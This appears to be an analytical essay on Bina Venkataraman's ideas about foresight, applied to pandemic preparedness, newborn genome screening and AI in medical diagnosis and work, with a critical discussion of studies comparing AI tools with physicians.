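Venkataraman explained to Scott that early action meant "asking people to act now to prevent a hypothetical future". This is particularly hard in an epidemic. If cases double every three days, a government that waits two weeks will face about 25 times as many (2 to the power of 14/3). But at the start of those two weeks hardly anyone knows a patient, so closing the schools looks like an overreaction, and it may still look like one afterwards if it works.

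Scott reports that Venkataraman cited the economists Helga Fehr-Duda and Ernst Fehr for the idea that people sacrifice more readily for a clear and predictable outcome than for a vague greater good. This only partly matches their argument in *Game human nature*, a 2016 comment article in *Nature*. Fehr-Duda and Fehr do expect voters to oppose spending on climate change because the benefits are uncertain and will stay invisible for a long time. But they also describe experiments in which people choose between a certain $100 and an even chance of $200 or nothing. Many take the certain money if the payment is immediate but gamble if it is a year away. People seem to tolerate risk better when the outcome is distant, which may help explain why a virus on another continent worried so few Americans in January.

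But Fehr-Duda and Fehr write that hundreds of studies show people often take others' well-being into account. Many people are "conditional cooperators", who will carry their share of a burden as long as others do the same. In experiments, cooperation tends to break down unless the group can punish those who take advantage of it.

This fits the spring of 2020 rather well. A shopkeeper may be willing to close for a month if she expects her competitors to close too. A clear rule gives her that expectation, and a president who compares the virus to flu weakens it. Without it, she could stay open even if she vividly imagined the harm ahead. Fehr-Duda and Fehr also suggest that people may change their behaviour when they can see the harm of doing nothing, but in an epidemic the most convincing sight is a full hospital, and by the time hospitals fill, infections have been doubling for weeks.

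Venkataraman also told Scott that it helps individuals to focus on a future in which things get better and then make the decisions that contribute to it, an approach she had learned from the psychologist Tracy Gleason. She said people had more choices than they thought, including how much they exposed others to the virus and whether they gave to food banks. This is sensible advice for someone stuck at home in March, though it could do little about the shortage of medical supplies.

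### Her later appearances, 2020 to 2023

She spoke about thinking ahead several more times, but her published remarks add little about Covid-19. The episode summary for At Distance's *Bina Venkataraman on the Planet as a Shared Heirloom* lists replacing short-term metrics with milestones, imaginative empathy, and the need for opinion pages to put evidence-based thinkers ahead of ideological diversity. On 30 September 2020 she discussed her book *The Optimist's Telescope* online with David Boardman, a journalism dean, for the Metcalf Institute. On its event page, the institute asks whether people can do better at thinking ahead "even amid urgent crises", but the page gives no answer from her.

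Speaking about the pandemic at the University of Southern California's commencement on 14 May 2021, Venkataraman told graduates that they had overcome "trauma and adversity" and had been "forged in the fire of history", according to *A commencement two years in the making begins* (Schmidt, 2021). Most of her advice was about courage. As a young reporter, she had written a story about Senator Ted Kennedy's opposition to an offshore wind farm, and he was so angry that he called nearly every editor at the paper. She refused to back down. The Daily Trojan's *Week-long commencement celebrates classes of 2020 and 2021* (2021) reports that she also hoped the graduates would imagine "things that others can't see".

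Courage is a useful addition to her theory. In the TED talk, Hirai has to fight for higher ground, and Thailand's chief meteorologist lost his post after asking for tsunami sirens. Someone who foresees a disaster still has to persuade people who would rather not hear about it. Institutions can make this easier by protecting employees who bring bad news.

In June 2023 Venkataraman discussed Fukushima again. NPR's *Why some societies successfully prepare for the future* (2023) summarises her view that some disasters happen because people don't look far enough ahead or far enough back. She talked about how to mark nuclear waste for people 10,000 years from now, who might think a skull and crossbones meant a pirate theme park. One proposal was to breed cats whose fur would turn green near the waste. She would rather have each generation explain the danger to the next. She didn't mention Covid-19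 in the broadcast segment, although a pandemic that had killed millions seems an obvious thing for a society to remember.

### Did people lack imagination or information?

The pandemic clearly supports Venkataraman's more modest claim, that warnings aren't enough. It is much weaker evidence that the problem was a lack of imagination. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, the Obama administration set up a White House office for global health security, so somebody had imagined another outbreak and acted on the memory of the last one. The BMJ article reports that the Trump administration eliminated the office in May 2018 and, in late 2019, ended PREDICT, a programme that looked for viruses with pandemic potential.

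Closing PREDICT also meant losing a source of information, and ordinary citizens lacked information for a different reason. A man who went to a crowded bar in early March because the president had told him the virus was like flu had believed a false statement from someone he trusted. He hadn't necessarily failed to imagine what could happen. This resembles Rosenthal's objection about tobacco and fossil fuels, except that here the government gave the misleading reassurance.

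In March 2020, Venkataraman diagnosed a failure of leadership that called for accountability. That diagnosis is more about what voters punish and reward than about what leaders can imagine, and I think it was the better explanation. A fairer test of collective memory could compare countries that received the same warnings in January 2020 but had different experiences of SARS and MERS. Even if the countries with recent outbreaks acted sooner, they might have done so because they had kept the laboratories and quarantine laws from those outbreaks, rather than because their people had more vivid memories.

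## Emerging technology and artificial intelligence, 2020 to 2026

The earliest remarks on artificial intelligence covered here also come from the Long Now Boston event of 2 March 2020. According to Long Now Boston's summary, computing, social media and AI all have great promise but have had "significant missteps", and people need to experiment because it is still early. Refusing a technology such as cloning or AI outright might avoid an ethical problem but forgo very large benefits. The organisers add that society has to decide which technologies to support, and when to speed them up or slow them down.

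The organisers don't attribute any of this to Venkataraman by name. She shared the stage with William Powers, a journalist and technologist who has written a book about digital life, so some of it could be his. But it fits what she said later and is probably a fair guide to her position in 2020.

Experimenting works best when mistakes are small and easy to undo. A city can run 20 automated buses on two routes, count the collisions, and take the buses off the road if there are too many. But billions of people already had social media accounts by the time researchers were arguing about its effects on teenagers. A government can usually lift a ban on a technology, although a ten-year ban means losing ten years of benefits, and for some patients that loss is permanent. It may be unable to withdraw a technology that has already spread. The case for slowing down therefore depends a great deal on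 how hard the technology would be to reverse.

The organisers also recommend building social media and automated transport around measurement and reward systems "directed by human foresight and human values". This applies Venkataraman's complaint about measuring and rewarding the wrong things to software. If a program ranks posts by clicks, and outrage gets clicks, users will see more outrage, whether or not anybody at the company wants that. The company could instead ask people the next day whether they were glad they had read something, which would be a better measure but a slower one, and most people wouldn't answer. The phrase "human values" also doesn't specify whose values should count, and a teenager, her parents and an advertiser want different things from social media.

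### Genetic testing for newborns

In a Washington Post column quoted by MIT News, Venkataraman wrote that "genetic testing of babies needs to expand" if children with rare diseases are to benefit from biomedical breakthroughs. She argued that screening newborns' genomes for known genetic diseases could also give scientists insights that lead to treatments for thousands of illnesses that now have no cure. The column probably dates from 2023, because in November of that year she briefed journalists on the case for newborn screening at the National Press Foundation.

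One worry is that such testing will frighten parents. Robert Green, a geneticist at Harvard Medical School, began the first randomised trial in 2013. According to The New York Times' *With Genetic Testing, How Much Information Is Too Much?* (2026), he sequenced 159 infants and looked for disease-causing variants in more than 4,000 genes. The results did not make parents more anxious or disrupt their bond with the child, even though more than 11 per cent of the babies had mutations in disease-related genes.

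That percentage amounts to about 18 babies. The other 141 or so families had no such finding to worry about, and their calm would dominate any average. The trial is therefore better evidence that testing is generally harmless than that receiving bad news is harmless.

The bioethicist Lainie Ross worries mainly about the families who get bad news. She points out in KVCR News' *Would you want to know what's in your baby's DNA?* (2026) that having the gene doesn't mean a child will get the disease. She fears that healthy children will become "patients in waiting", whose parents wonder at every sneeze whether the illness has started. She also thinks the new tests could damage trust in the screening hospitals already do. Green remains optimistic and now leads BEACONS, a project to find out whether free sequencing can be offered to families in seven states.

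Venkataraman's own book offers a way to sort out this disagreement, although she doesn't seem to have used it for this purpose. If information isn't enough on its own, it makes sense to ask whether a family can act on a result. They can if it reveals a treatable disease, because a doctor can start treatment before the child falls ill. A raised risk of something incurable gives the family nothing to act on, though researchers may still learn from it, and their work may help children born decades later. So some of today's parents would carry a worry mainly for the benefit of other people's future children. That may be worthwhile, but someone should explain it to the parents before they agree.

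### AI and rare diseases

Venkataraman's clearest statement on AI is *Can AI solve medical mysteries?*, published in the Post on 15 November 2023. It argues that AI "could almost certainly make things better" for people with rare diseases, an estimated 30 million in the United States. There are thousands of these diseases, and Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School told her that most doctors will never have seen or even heard of many of them.

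*Have a medical mystery?* (2023), a summary of the column by the health-care research firm Advisory Board, retells two cases. In the first, a mother had taken her son to 17 doctors for chronic pain before she gave his medical information to ChatGPT. It suggested tethered cord syndrome, in which tissue holds the spinal cord in place and stretches it. A neurosurgeon then confirmed an underlying spina bifida that surgery could relieve. In the second, Venkataraman's niece had classic signs of Prader-Willi syndrome at birth, including floppy muscles and trouble sucking, but no doctor diagnosed it until she was five.

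Venkataraman also cites figures from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a federal programme for patients whom other doctors could not diagnose. Expert reviewers can diagnose as many as 11 per cent of the patients referred to it each year just by looking closely at existing lab results and doctors' notes. Kohane was working with the computer scientist Matt Might, whose son had died of a rare disease, to train a language model to do this faster. Another Harvard tool, SHEPHERD, uses neural networks to find patients with similar conditions and identify the genes that might be responsible.

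These are good examples of her view that people often fail to use the information they have, but they also complicate that view. In the book, data and algorithms supply forecasts and people supply the judgment, but a program that picks out the three facts that matter from a thick file is doing part of what most of us would call judgment.

The anecdotes may make a chatbot look more reliable than it is, because newspapers are less likely to report on a mother whose chatbot sent her to the wrong specialist. Screening for a rare disease can also produce far more false alarms than correct diagnoses. Suppose a disease affects 1 baby in 20,000, and a program catches every case but wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy babies. Among a million babies, it will find all 50 who are ill and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 flagged baby in 200 has the disease. A flag is much more likely to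 be correct for a child who has already seen 17 doctors without an answer, since they have mostly ruled out the common explanations. The same program could therefore be very useful in Kohane's network but a nuisance in an ordinary clinic.

Venkataraman was aware that AI could mislead people, and wrote that the trouble with relying on it "is that we don't yet know how much we can trust it". She wanted governments to make companies disclose what data they used to train any chatbot that people consult for medical advice, and to protect the privacy of patients' records. She also wanted independent researchers to evaluate the advice, and medical boards to certify particular models so that patients know which are credible.

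Disclosure would help researchers notice, for example, that a model had learned mostly from studies of one population. But patients also need to know how often the model is wrong about people like them, and finding that out requires testing. Independent evaluation is therefore the most useful of these proposals. Certification requires the same testing, and companies now replace their models so often that a board could easily certify one that is about to be withdrawn. The board would have to repeat the tests with each new version or certify the company's testing procedure instead.

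She concluded that avoiding a dystopian future "hinges on discernment in how and when we use AI". She argued that sick people most need "compassion, curiosity and care", which she thought humans at their best still provided better than machines.

### AI at work and in the news

She appears to apply the same idea to business, judging by Stern Strategy Group's promotional page about her, last modified in November 2025. The page advertises a talk called "How to Avoid the Trap of Short-Term Thinking on AI", and most of the argument is in the bureau's words. The bureau writes that leaders are tempted to adopt AI for immediate cost savings, and will make wiser decisions if they think further ahead and put human values and talents at the centre. It quotes Venkataraman as saying that AI should "complement, rather than impair, human judgment", and that leaders should be discerning about how and when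 they use it.

The link to her older warning about quarterly profits is clear, though neither she nor the bureau states it. Suppose a law firm has software draft the contracts that ten trainees used to draft. This year's accounts will show the saving, but not the risk that in eight years, when the firm needs partners who can spot a bad contract, nobody will have learned how.

But whether the firm is being short-sighted depends on how good the software will be in eight years. If it can check contracts better than a partner can, the firm will have lost little by not training new partners. So even a patient and humane manager needs a forecast of how AI will develop, or at least a plan that works under several forecasts, such as keeping four trainees instead of ten.

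Competition makes it harder. A rival that cuts all ten can lower its fees and take clients now, then later try to hire the partners the patient firm paid to train. Eagle Capital's patient investors faced a similar problem in their five poor years. If every firm benefits from a supply of trained lawyers but would rather somebody else paid for it, a talk to one firm's leaders won't do much. A professional body might do more by requiring every firm to provide a certain amount of supervised training.

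Venkataraman has also worked on how journalists cover AI. The Pulitzer Center lists her as a coach in its AI Spotlight Series, a training programme for reporters and editors led by the journalist Karen Hao. In November 2025 the Center said the course teaches them to hold companies and governments accountable "while avoiding both hype and unnecessary alarmism". This description doesn't show which warnings about AI Venkataraman considers alarmist. Her website, *Bina Venkataraman*, only briefly describes her move to a fund that supports public-interest information in the age of AI, but the move suggests that she takes AI's effect on what people know seriously.

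Another recorded event, Wellesley College's *Frontiers of Change*, was a public dialogue on innovation with Nicole Wong, who advises technology companies on privacy and AI governance. Wellesley lists Venkataraman's titles at the Post, so the event took place before she left in August 2025. Its description of the event doesn't include either speaker's arguments.

No statement by Venkataraman has turned up on AI alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend), the risk that AI could cause human extinction, or whether companies should pause its development. She may well have discussed these topics in a column or talk that is harder to find. The closest thing is the organisers' 2020 phrase about slowing technologies down. It is not evidence of support for a pause, because the same sentence also mentions speeding technologies up and was written more than two years before ChatGPT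 came out.

### Does human judgment still improve the answer?

Her advice that AI should complement human judgment assumes that humans have something to add, as many doctors believe they do. In The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (2026), the neurologist Lee Schwamm said that a doctor can reason from limited or imperfect information, whereas a chatbot is "just really good at matching patterns and making predictions" from the patient data it gets, and can't extract that data itself. His contrast closely resembles Venkataraman's distinction between forecasting and foresight.

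Eight months later, in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI described a study it had published in *Science*. In this study, its system, MAI-DxO, did have to gather the information. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 per cent of the time and physicians with reference materials 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

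The journal's case conferences are a demanding test. *If A.I. Can Diagnose Patients, What Are Doctors For?* describes them as the gold standard of diagnostic reasoning, and doctors have often checked the answers against an autopsy. In a hospital, a generalist with such a patient would call a specialist, so 36 per cent understates what a medical team can do. Simulations also present the findings in words, after somebody has already felt the abdomen or noticed the limp. Even so, AI is no longer limited to the information a doctor gives it.

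The comparison pits doctors against the AI, so it doesn't show how well they would do together. The scores do make it possible to work out roughly what a doctor would have to do to improve on the AI's answers. If the two make their mistakes independently, 100 cases of each kind would divide like this:

| | Very hard cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 30 | 38 |
| Only the AI right | 53 | 42 |
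| Only the doctor right | 6 | 9 |
| Both wrong | 11 | 11 |

A doctor who always knew which answer to trust would raise the score to 89 in both columns. But on the very hard cases, she has 6 chances to correct the AI and 53 chances to overrule it wrongly. Even if she corrects all 6 mistakes, she lowers the score if she also rejects more than 6 of the 53 correct answers, or about one in nine. Her real odds are probably worse, because a case the AI gets wrong is likely to be hard for her too.

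Experiments in which people use AI suggest that this is hard to do. *A Better Way to Think About AI*, an essay in favour of AI that works with professionals instead of replacing them, cites a 2024 MIT study in which radiologists' diagnoses became less accurate when they used an AI tool called CheXpert.

In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) reported a more encouraging result. They randomly assigned 92 practising physicians to manage five cases, based on real patients, with either their usual resources or those plus GPT-4. Experts scored the answers. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. But GPT-4 alone did about as well as the physicians who used it. The difference was 0.9 points, and the margin of error ran from 9 points worse than GPT-4 alone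 to 7 points better, so the physicians' contribution could have been useful or harmful.

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), reports the experiment most relevant to the patients in Venkataraman's 2023 column, who consult a chatbot at home. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used one of three chatbots, and the rest used any source they liked. When given the scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who used the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than those who chose their own sources. Participants often left out details the chatbot needed or didn't take up its correct suggestions.

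These chatbots are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for information the user has left out. The results still support Venkataraman's emphasis on how people use AI, since the same model was excellent or nearly useless depending on who was typing. They give less support to the idea that human judgment will usually improve the AI's answer, because the failures in Bean's experiment came mainly from the users.

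Her advice therefore needs to be more specific about which human judgment AI should complement. When a diagnosis has a right answer, a hospital might do best to let doctors overrule the AI only for a stated reason, such as something they saw in the examination room, and to track how often those decisions were right. But when an 85-year-old woman must choose between a risky operation and spending the time at home, the choice depends on what she wants from the years she has left, even though the AI may estimate her chances better than her surgeon can.
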